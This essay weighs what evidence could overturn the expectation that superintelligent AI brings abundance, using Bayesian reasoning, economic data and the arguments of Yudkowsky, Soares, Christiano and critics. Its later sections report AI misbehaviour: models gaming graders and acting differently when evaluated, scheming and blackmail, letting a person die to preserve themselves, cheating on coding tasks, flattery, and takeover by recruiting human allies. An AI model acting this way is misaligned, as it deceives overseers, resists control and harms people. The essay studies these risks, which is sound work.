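# Whether evidence could justify giving up the expectation that superintelligent AI will bring abundance

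## What the abundance view claims and how evidence bears on it

The abundance view is the expectation that superintelligence will bring very large gains in health, wealth and freedom to people in general. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive work, from scientific research to planning and persuasion. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to. Sam Altman, who runs one of them, OpenAI, predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Dario Amodei, who runs another, Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and create "a world of abundance and empowerment".

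The best-known reason for doubting that superintelligent AI will bring abundance is misalignment. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers don't write a system's goals into it directly. They train it by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, and the goals it learns may differ from the ones they had in mind. Misalignment in a weak system is usually a minor problem that people can fix, but in a superintelligence it might lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

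What evidence would justify giving up the abundance view depends on which part of the view the evidence bears on.

### Five claims in one

The abundance view sounds like a single prediction, but it contains at least five.

1. People will build superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence can produce vast gains.
3. It will do what people want, or at least let people correct it.
4. The gains will reach people in general.
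5. People can repair the mistakes they make along the way.

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini take up claim 1. They treat the question of whether AI will transform society as prior to whether it will help or harm. They call people who think it will transform society "transformationalists." Strong transformationalists hold that the change is bound to come, while weak ones think it likely under certain conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, set the conditions that present technological trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible. A long stall in AI progress would count against claim 1, and so equally against the abundance view and the fear of superintelligence, which both depend on it.

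The same is largely true of the second claim, since a system strong enough to end disease is presumably strong enough to do great damage. The evidence on this claim concerns how fast research can go. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, argues that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, but unevenly. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, while fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less. Ten years of disappointing drug trials would therefore be a reason to scale back the second claim, but not evidence about whether AI systems obey.

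Claim 3 concerns misalignment. Its second half is easier to satisfy than its first, because a system might have somewhat wrong goals and still let people switch it off and retrain it. If researchers found that more capable systems resisted correction more skilfully, that would count heavily against claim 3, but it would not undermine claim 2 and might even support it.

A superintelligence that did exactly what its owners wanted would satisfy claim 3 but could still leave most people with nothing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself, and rejects the "all or nothing" idea that everything depends on alignment. Claim 4 could also fail in a milder way, through greater inequality. The International Monetary Fund judged in January 2024, as Computer Weekly reported, that AI will "likely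 worsen overall inequality" unless policymakers intervene. That forecast concerns AI in general, so it is weak evidence about an economy run by superintelligence, but it does bear on who gets the gains.

The fifth claim separates outcomes from which people can still correct course from irreversible ones. Most technologies have improved through trial and error. MacAskill's paper argues that this may not keep working, because technology might accelerate while human deliberation does not. In its thought experiment, a century of events happens ten times as fast, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

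The abundance view needs several things to go right, so someone can be confident in each part and much less confident in the whole. If each of the five claims has a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole view has a chance of 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. That figure is a little low, because if people can notice and undo a failure, as in claim 5, an early failure of claim 3 or 4 need not spoil the outcome. Breaking a forecast into parts can still expose a mistake in it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes one of his own in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). In an earlier report, he had put the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5 percent, and the probability that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65 percent. Together the numbers implied that, once such systems existed, he would be about 92 percent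 confident that humanity would avoid such a catastrophe. When he imagined facing one of these systems, he found he would be much more frightened than that, and he decided that 5 percent was too low.

### Forecast and policy

The forecast that abundance is likely is not enough to support a policy of building superintelligence quickly, because that decision also depends on how bad the less likely outcomes are and on what would be lost by waiting. A commenter on the forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* drew a similar distinction between cautious predictions and cautious decisions, using an example from the early months of COVID. Many people, including epidemiologists, pointed out that evidence for masks was lacking, but did not suggest wearing masks anyway. Yet a person who doubts that a mask works can sensibly wear one until the studies come in. The commenter was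 sceptical that this distinction explains much of the disagreement over AI.

Amodei and Altman both expect AI to bring abundance, but both argue against developing it at full speed. In the essay where he predicts cures and abundance, Amodei also argues that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, so that work on the risks can keep up. Altman took a similar position on a podcast in December 2026, as Sanders (2026) reported for Newsweek in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. He still expected society to get "way richer". But he called for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, because his confidence that nothing would go wrong for people was "not super-high".

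Conversely, someone may think catastrophe fairly likely and still want to build quickly, perhaps because people are dying now of diseases that superintelligence might cure. The threshold probability, above which the risk is no longer worth taking, depends partly on a person's values.

The forecast may itself depend on the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Statements of the abundance view often include a similar condition in passing. Altman promises that abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)" could bring almost anything else. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes the abundance in his earlier writing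 as belonging to a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks.

How likely a person thinks abundance is can depend on what they assume about how AI will be developed. They might put the chance at 90 percent if developers are careful and 60 percent if developers race. News that safety work was falling behind would then lower the second estimate but could leave the first unchanged. That person would have good reason to change their mind about what companies should do, while staying just as hopeful about what superintelligence could bring.

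### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' theorem is the usual way to work out how far an observation should change a forecast. In this approach, a person holds a claim with some probability and updates, or changes that probability, on learning something new.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19. The rule is then a single multiplication:

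new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American mortality figures. About 57 percent of the people who died in the United States in 2000 were 75 or older, compared with fewer than 6 percent of those who lived through the year. Learning that a randomly chosen American was that old therefore multiplies the odds that they died that year by about ten. The probability rises from 0.9 percent to only 8.2 percent, because it started so low.

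Now take someone who gives catastrophe a probability of 5 percent. They learn of something four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Odds of 1 to 19 become 4 to 19, and 4 out of 23 is about 17 percent. A second observation of the same strength would bring the odds to 16 to 19, and a third to 64 to 19. The starting point makes a large difference:

| Starting probability of catastrophe | After one such observation | After three |
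|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.4 percent | 6 percent |
| 5 percent | 17 percent | 77 percent |
| 50 percent | 80 percent | 98 percent |

The last column assumes that the three observations are independent. Three news stories about one experiment count once.

An event, however alarming, leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally probable whether superintelligence turns out well or badly, because its likelihood ratio is then 1. The same is true of an impressive medical breakthrough if people who expect catastrophe predicted it as confidently as people who expect abundance.

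The effect of evidence also depends on the rival hypotheses, and the abundance view has more than one. Evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. Suppose a person gives 70 percent to abundance, 25 percent to a future in which a few owners keep the gains, and 5 percent to catastrophe. They then see wages fall while profits soar, which they think is twice as likely in the second future as in either of the others. The proportions become 70, 50 and 5, so the probability of abundance falls to 56 percent, that of a few owners keeping the gains rises to 40 percent, and that of catastrophe falls to 4 percent. An observation can therefore count substantially against the abundance view without supporting warnings of extinction.

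None of this guarantees agreement. People who start from different probabilities can still agree on a likelihood ratio when they have frequencies to consult, as doctors do with the error rates of a diagnostic test. But nobody has a sample of safe and dangerous superintelligences from which to estimate how often each kind produces a given warning sign, so people disagree about the ratio as well as the starting probabilities. The theory offers limited help in choosing those starting probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes subjective Bayesians, who permit any internally consistent set of starting probabilities. On their account, two people can watch the same events, update without error and still disagree widely for a long time.

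### Conservation of expected evidence

If seeing something would raise a probability, then looking for it and not finding it must lower that probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, named this principle in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). It follows from a basic identity of probability theory. For a claim H and a possible observation E,

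P(H) = P(H if E) × P(E) + P(H if not E) × P(not E)

The probability a person assigns to a claim now must equal the average of the probabilities they might assign after seeing the evidence, each weighted by how likely it is.

The absence of a warning sign is reassuring only to the extent that the sign would have been likely to appear if the danger were real. Suppose the sign has a 40 percent chance of appearing if the danger is real and a 10 percent chance if it is not. Seeing it takes the person who started at 5 percent to 17 percent, as before. Its absence has a 60 percent chance if the danger is real and a 90 percent chance if it is not, a ratio of two-thirds, which takes them down to about 3.4 percent. If the chances of seeing the sign were 80 and 20 percent, the ratio for seeing it would still be four, but its absence would take them down to 1.3 percent. If the chances were 4 and 1 percent,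 its absence would take them down only to about 4.9 percent.

A person may still be able to guess which way their estimate will move. Carlsmith gave an example in 2023, when GPT-6 was still a distant prospect. Someone is 80 percent sure that GPT-6 will be frighteningly clever. They would put the probability of catastrophe at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it is not, so their probability today should be 42 percent. They have an 80 percent chance of becoming more worried, by 8 percentage points, and a 20 percent chance of becoming less worried, by 32 points. They should not say 10 percent today while expecting to be at 50 percent when the model arrives.

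This means a person should never think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that their probability will rise tenfold, because that possibility alone would push the average of their possible future probabilities above their current one. Carlsmith applies this limit to people who put catastrophe below one in a thousand and say they are waiting for conventional academic work to persuade them. If they think there is a 10 percent chance that such work will appear, and it would take them above 1 percent, their current probability is too low. The limit also applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone who is 99.99 percent sure must think it less than 1 percent likely that they will ever drop to 99 percent.

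Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and published an attack on their trials in 1631. The trials treated a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, since witches take care to appear virtuous. A person who holds the abundance view reasons in this way if they count every success of AI in its favour, and every alarming failure as well because developers caught it early. So does a person who expects catastrophe and takes bad behaviour in an AI system as a sign of misalignment and good behaviour as a sign of concealment. The second person may fairly reply that good behaviour shows little, since a clever misaligned system would also behave well. But if good behaviour in a test never lowers their confidence in catastrophe, bad behaviour in that test cannot raise it.

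Yudkowsky later attracted the same suspicion. He described learning more about a subject and realising that almost any specific fact would have moved his opinion in the same direction, which the post *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* (2022) says "smelled like a violation" of his own law. His description can also be read harmlessly. Someone who notices that every detail they learn makes them more worried should become more worried straight away. After that, they should expect pleasant and unpleasant surprises to balance out, taking into account both how likely and how large they are.

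The law does rule out a view that observation can support but never damage. If no possible observation would lower a probability, none can raise it, because the average of the possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the starting probability. Someone may hold such a view on other grounds, such as an argument from first principles, though whether arguments count as evidence is disputed. In a passage that Lawfare quoted, Amodei asks that the search for signs of danger be honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". People who search for signs of coming abundance have the same obligation. If someone gives abundance a probability of exactly 1, no evidence can lower it under Bayes' rule.

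## The case for expecting abundance

People who expect abundance mostly argue from a shortage of experts. New medicines, cheaper energy and better machines all depend on skilled people working out how to make them, and such people take decades to train. If AI made expert thinking plentiful, the argument goes, whatever depends on it would come sooner.

Amodei makes the most detailed version of this case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone on a task for weeks, running laboratory equipment or telling people which experiments to do. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He describes what could follow "if everything goes right", so he assumes that the AI would do what people want.

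### From cheap thinking to longer lives

The amount of research people do grows by about 4 percent a year. AI companies expand the computing power they use to run models about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, these trends together would let the number of AI workers grow 25-fold a year. Once AI did as much research as people do, the total amount of research would grow far faster than it ever has.

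Doubling research less than doubles progress, because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. The paper estimates that achieving a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research, which is nearly a doubling every year. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, it raises the requirement to 10,000-fold. Its conservative projection for AI is a ten-million-fold increase, which would meet that requirement even if it were a thousand times too high. But the century of progress is an average across all fields, so the fastest fields could produce it even if medicine made no progress.

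Amodei's essay argues that medicine would advance. For each task, he asks how much greater intelligence would help and what else the task needs. An air force short of planes, for example, gains nothing from more pilots. In biology, the limits besides intelligence include how fast cells grow, the scarcity of clean data and the great complexity of bodies.

Amodei still thinks intelligence matters most, because he estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same people tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. The discoveries also tend to come late. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guesses that powerful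 AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He doubts that it could fit 100 years into one, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

This is informed guesswork by a former biologist. Its weakest part is probably the claim that discoveries come late, because almost any discovery looks overdue in hindsight.

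New treatments also have to pass clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and it takes a huge study to detect a small benefit. Very effective treatments move faster. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months, for example. He expects AI to eventually end most cancer and infectious disease, and perhaps extend the human lifespan to 150 years.

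Making goods cheaper takes more than research. Altman expects robots to mine, drive and run factories, and so to build more robots, while automated construction of data centres pushes the price of intelligence down towards the price of electricity. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm a16z, argues that the savings would reach ordinary people. When firms can make more with less, he says, prices fall, and customers spend what they save on other things, which creates new industries and jobs. He argues that if machines ever replaced all human labour, prices would drop to almost nothing. *Marc Andreessen’s vision of the digital daemon* (Carrigan, 2024) reproduces his list of what AI makes possible, which runs from curing all diseases to interstellar travel.

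Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expects "radical abundance", though Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that he expects a turbulent decade first.

Amodei is less sure that AI can fix poverty than that it can invent things, because economies depend on laws, habits and honest government. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20 percent a year, which would make an economy about six times larger in ten years. Ignoring population growth, that would take sub-Saharan Africa from roughly $2,000 a person to $12,000. He also sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace.

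### What AI had achieved by the end of 2026

For years the standard example of AI speeding up science was AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that solved the problem of predicting a protein's structure in 2020. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) describes that problem as a fifty-year grand challenge. But AlphaFold does only one job, and the argument for abundance depends on AI that can do most of what a scientist does.

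The best evidence that superintelligent AI is coming is from mathematics. A LessWrong writer, djbinder, counted 32 of the field's 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results (*Quantifying the mathocalypse*). That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. Expert thinking has very quickly become far more plentiful in at least one field.

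Mathematics is also the field where the other shortages Amodei describes matter least, because a proof needs no cell cultures, volunteers or permits. The results therefore strongly support the first step of the argument but provide little evidence for the later ones. They are also weak evidence for abundance over catastrophe, since people who fear superintelligence also expected AI to become very good at mathematics.

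Weather forecasting affects ordinary life more directly. AFP reported in November 2026 that DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. An extra day's warning can save lives. But forecasters have decades of weather records and find out within days whether a forecast was right, while drug developers have neither advantage.

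Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 copies of its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. This is the kind of discovery Amodei had in mind. But as CNN reported in October, nobody yet knew what the system did, and Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher in Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. Even if Claude deserves full credit, biologists would still have to turn the system into a tool, use the tool to develop a treatment, and test the treatment on patients. None of these achievements has yet made people in general live longer or made most goods cheaper.

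### The record of past technologies

Abundance also depends on things not going badly wrong, and people who expect it appeal to history on this point. Andreessen points out that electric lighting, cars, radio and the Internet all set off moral panics. He accepts that many useful technologies have also done harm, but thinks the panics made real problems harder to deal with. Altman expects people to make many mistakes with superintelligence, some of them serious, and to "learn and adapt quickly". Flying became safe in this way, as investigators studied crashes and manufacturers and airlines fixed the problems the investigators found.

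The physicist Nielsen (2024) begins *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* with the worry that science keeps giving individuals more power to do damage. Yet over the past four centuries, while that power grew fastest, violence between people declined and life became safer. One common explanation, which he takes seriously, is that people built institutions and norms that improved safety faster than technology added danger.

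On this account, institutions achieved the good record, and it could end if they fell behind. People sold asbestos and leaded petrol as benefits long before others managed to restrict them. Both did terrible harm, but slowly enough for the survivors to find the cause and act.

Nielsen thinks superintelligence would probably speed up the discovery of what he calls recipes for ruin, which are cheap, simple instructions that a small group could use to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but that is only limited reassurance, because destroying a city by bringing two lumps of metal together would have sounded absurd before physicists understood nuclear fission. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could be dangerous in this way if it served a doomsday cult.

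Andreessen proposes using AI to defend against misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. There is some historical support for this, since people have usually found ways to live with dangerous inventions. But they usually had years or decades to adapt, and faster research would leave them less time.

### The anthropic shadow

A stranger objection is that having survived biases what people learn from the past. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to study it, so people who look into their past will always find that they survived it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that historical records therefore lead people to underestimate how often potentially fatal disasters happen.

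In their example, a planet has a 50 percent chance of a supervolcanic eruption in each period, and life has a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Out of 100 such planets, 50 have an eruption in one period and life survives on 5 of them, while the other 50 have none. That leaves 55 planets with anyone to keep records, and only 5 of those, or one in 11, have had an eruption. The true rate is one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

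Human evolution may also have depended on a catastrophe of just the right size. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that only a narrow range of impacts at the end of the age of the dinosaurs would have led to human beings appearing when they did.

The objection implies that a long history without disaster is poor evidence of safety. The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the objection is mistaken, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence. A historian on Mars, whose existence did not depend on Earth's volcanoes, would take Earth's long survival as a sign that fatal eruptions are rare. People on Earth know the same facts about the eruptions, so they should draw the same conclusion.

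Comparing two possible eruption rates in the volcano example shows where the two sides disagree. The record covers 11 periods with one eruption, which life survived, and the true rate could be one eruption every two periods or one every 11.

- Life is about 280 times as likely to last all 11 periods at the lower rate.
- Given that life did last, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate.
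- Together these give a likelihood ratio of about 70 in favour of the lower rate, which is the rate the survivors would read off their record.

Ćirković and colleagues were right that survivors' records contain unusually few eruptions. Thomas argues that they overlooked how strongly survival itself supports a low rate. His reply rests on the disputed premise that people should reason from known chances in the ordinary way even when the outcome affects how many people ever live. Still, it is persuasive for dangers that were present throughout the record.

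Superintelligence was not among the dangers humanity has survived so far. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the long survival of *Homo sapiens* to estimate the risk from natural causes. By Thomas's account of their figures, 200,000 years of survival would be a million times more likely if the yearly risk of extinction were one in 100 million than if it were one in 14,000. But their estimate deliberately leaves out dangers that people create. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, note that anything capable of killing everyone would have to be historically very improbable or entirely unprecedented, so its likelihood is deeply uncertain.

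The record of inventions has the same gap. If a hundred powerful inventions had each carried an independent 3 percent risk of extinction, humanity would have had about a 5 percent chance of surviving them all. Survival is good evidence that the typical invention was safer than that, but it is evidence about superintelligence only if superintelligence resembles those inventions. Andreessen thinks it does, because AI is a program that people own and control "like any other technology". People who worry about misalignment reject that comparison, so the historical record cannot settle their disagreement with him.

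### How abundance could fail without a catastrophe

Andreessen asks people who fear AI for a testable hypothesis. People who expect AI to bring abundance should offer one too. Their expectation could prove wrong without anyone dying, because superintelligence might arrive and behave well but still not produce abundance.

Economic growth is the obvious thing to watch. According to figures from The Economist, quoted by Outside the Beltway, world output grew by 0.1 percent a year before 1700 and by an average of 2.8 percent a year in the twentieth century, enough to double every 25 years. If output were still growing at about 3 percent a year ten years after AI could do nearly all expert work, that would be strong evidence against expecting abundance.

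This test works only if people agree in advance when the ten years begin, because a believer who moves the start date with each new model can never be proved wrong. Amodei's forecast starts from the arrival of powerful AI, but the systems of 2026 meet only part of his definition. They prove previously unproved theorems but do not yet outdo the best experts in most fields.

Output is also an imperfect measure, since a cure that becomes a thousand times cheaper may reduce measured spending while making people much better off. Death rates are harder to dispute. According to Amodei, cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, and he thinks a reduction of 95 percent or more is possible. A 95 percent reduction in ten years would require them to fall by 26 percent a year.

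A shortfall might come from bottlenecks. If a drug takes ten years to develop and eight of those go on experiments and trials, even infinitely fast thinking saves only two. Regulation can also hold back inventions that work, as Amodei believes it did with nuclear power and supersonic flight. Software has bottlenecks too, even though it doesn't need to be tested on patients. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

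Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits in time, for instance by designing laboratory models that replace slow animal experiments. Nielsen also expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks, but thinks new ones will appear. A few slow years would therefore be weak evidence against abundance. But if new treatments still arrived at the old pace a decade after AI surpassed human biologists, it would be hard to keep believing that a lack of intelligence had been holding medicine back.

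The gains might also be real but go to few people. Andreessen thinks competition will prevent this, because the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everyone, which is why cars and mobile phones spread widely. This is a good argument about products but a weaker one about incomes, since owners want customers who can pay, and most people pay with what they earn from work.

Andreessen replies that technology makes workers more productive, so wages rise. Amodei thinks this will hold for a while, because people will find work in what remains as long as AI does only part of a job or does some jobs expensively. But in the long run he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that this is no longer true, and he says the present economic system will then stop making sense. He mentions a universal basic income as one possible part of the answer, but does not claim to have a solution.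 If wages collapsed and nothing replaced them, the abundance view would be false no matter how large the gains were.

The economy of 2026 offers only weak evidence about whether superintelligent AI will bring abundance. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, according to HRD America. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI since May 2023, and had estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above trend. Young workers may be doing worse, since the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August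 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

People who expect superintelligence to enrich everyone, people who expect a few owners to keep the gains, and people who expect catastrophe could all have predicted roughly these figures for 2026, because none of them thinks superintelligence exists yet. The likelihood ratios between these views are therefore close to 1. The gap in young people's employment is the most suggestive figure because it concerns who loses out. But it comes from an economy in which employers still need most people, and the harder question about superintelligence is what people would live on if employers no longer needed them.

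## The case for expecting catastrophe and the charge that it cannot be tested

Forecasts of abundance usually assume that superintelligence will do what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it almost certainly won't. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing goals that nobody meant to give it.

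### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

The argument has two main premises.

1. Training does not fix what an AI system comes to want.
2. An agent that is far stronger than people and wants something else would leave them no room.

In this argument, a system "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, whether or not it feels anything.

The first premise rests on the fact that many different motives can produce the same behaviour during training. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than...*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It may care about red barns, or it may like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours. Most likely it has a mixture of such preferences. Any of these would get the barn painted, but they would lead the AI to do very different things if it became much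 cleverer and could rearrange its surroundings.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw their main evidence from evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants, yet few people today want as many children as possible. Hardly anyone took the chance to have hundreds through sperm and egg banks. Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll asking whether people would pay one dollar to have a million children around the world each carry one of the respondent's chromosomes, which is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children. About 49 percent of more than 1,500 respondents refused. They warn against taking the poll too seriously, but it suggests that what humans want is now very different from what evolution selected for.

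One objection to the second premise is that an AI with strange goals might still care about people a little, and a superintelligence could presumably make everyone rich with a tiny fraction of what it controlled. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that flourishing people are not the most efficient means to most ends, so people will flourish only if the AI wants exactly that. An AI with something like a human concern for conservation might preserve humanity in an edited form, just as human conservationists might remove the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish until someone wished for everyone to die. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that these are illustrations, not predictions. The examples show that a small amount of caring could go badly wrong, but not how likely that is.

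The argument also depends on AI becoming far more capable than people. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Within a year, computer programs for the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire.

MIRI expects extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could in principle learn to build an AI that understands what they mean and does it. So by their own account, a large advance in understanding how training shapes an AI's goals would be a reason to worry less.

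In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith questions both premises. Developers first train current systems on a vast amount of human writing, so these systems have to learn early what people mean by honesty or harmlessness. Human ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness while natural selection was shaping them. Carlsmith also argues that strange motives are fatal mainly in a system that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can. Developers could instead aim for AI that follows instructions in safe ways, which he thinks leaves more room for error. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would last, because they expect that as a system becomes more capable, it will be harder to keep it willing to let people change it.

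The book claims that training is "vanishingly unlikely" to produce the intended goals. This is much harder to believe than the claim that training might fail, but a forecast of near-certain extinction needs the stronger claim.

### Christiano's more moderate case

Paul Christiano's case for alarm doesn't depend on success being nearly impossible. He led alignment research at OpenAI, helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He worries that training rewards models for high scores whether or not they have helped anyone, and that they are learning to game the grading, Forbes Australia reported from his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026.

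Suppose a company wants an AI to write honest summaries of research, but can reward only summaries that look honest to a checker. The AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to satisfy the checker, and the difference shows only where the checker makes mistakes. More checking doesn't fully solve this if the AI can tell when someone is checking. Christiano said in a lecture that models are already adjusting their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A system that aimed only for high scores might behave well while people controlled the grading, and stop once it was strong enough to control the grading itself.

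Christiano expects that an AI trying to escape human control could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble.

In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano called the risk of an AI takeover over the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and "significantly more" than 10 percent if developers move at full speed without precautions that would slow them down. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

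If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, these figures imply that at full speed the chance of a takeover, given that superintelligence arrives, is well over 30 percent (10 divided by 33). This roughly fits Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, which puts the chance of a disastrous end at 50 percent if developers go as fast as they can, though that number is Mowshowitz's paraphrase.

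A risk of 50 percent is very different from near certainty. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that better grading will help with the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will work out the solution while improving one another. Someone could accept his 10 percent for the coming year and still think abundance more likely than catastrophe, but they could not reasonably ignore the risk.

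Christiano has also changed his mind in response to events. Constantin reported that Christiano cited, among other things, the hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. Those results are evidence about how soon superintelligence might arrive, but not about whether it would obey.

### The charge of untestability

Marc Andreessen calls the fear of superintelligent AI unscientific. He asks what its testable hypothesis is, what would falsify that hypothesis, and how anyone would know that they were entering a danger zone.

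Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) develop the charge in detail in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they begin by noting that their critics say this will destroy the world. They argue that because Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes claims about what present training methods do, it should make predictions about the systems those methods have already produced. They do not demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They complain that the book's chapter on misalignment contains parables and almost no research. They also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict how easily developers would make language models friendly, and then treated this as something their theory had always allowed.

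They make three more specific objections.

**The analogy with evolution.** Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain none of what the animal learns during its life. Training an AI adjusts all the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. Barnett and colleagues think this is more like how a person learns. Someone raised in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too. If they are right, we can learn little about AI from evolution's failure to make people want many descendants.

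**Bad behaviour as evidence of human drives.** In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases that they think a theory of "alien drives" predicts:

- an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that schemed and blackmailed
- several models that chose to let a person die in an invented scenario so as to preserve themselves
- a model that cheated on coding tasks
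- a chatbot, Grok, that called itself "MechaHitler"
- a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users excessively
- chatbots that drew users into delusions

Barnett and colleagues reply that people blackmail, cheat, flatter and hate one another, so every item fits "human drives" better. They add that such behaviour is rare.

Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to an AI's friendly talk, because many possible goals could produce it. Barnett and colleagues object that many goals, including a plan to poison everyone, could also lead a coworker to bring home-made cookies to the office, yet no sensible person would suspect poison without specific evidence. They think it is equally unreasonable to suspect, without such evidence, that friendly AI systems are hiding murderous plans.

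### What the theory predicts

Yudkowsky and Soares do make one prediction about present systems. They expect AI to be helpful in situations like those in its training and to behave strangely in unusual ones. If training produced reliably kind systems, so much bad behaviour in unusual situations would be surprising. The six cases are therefore evidence against the view that making AI kind is easy.

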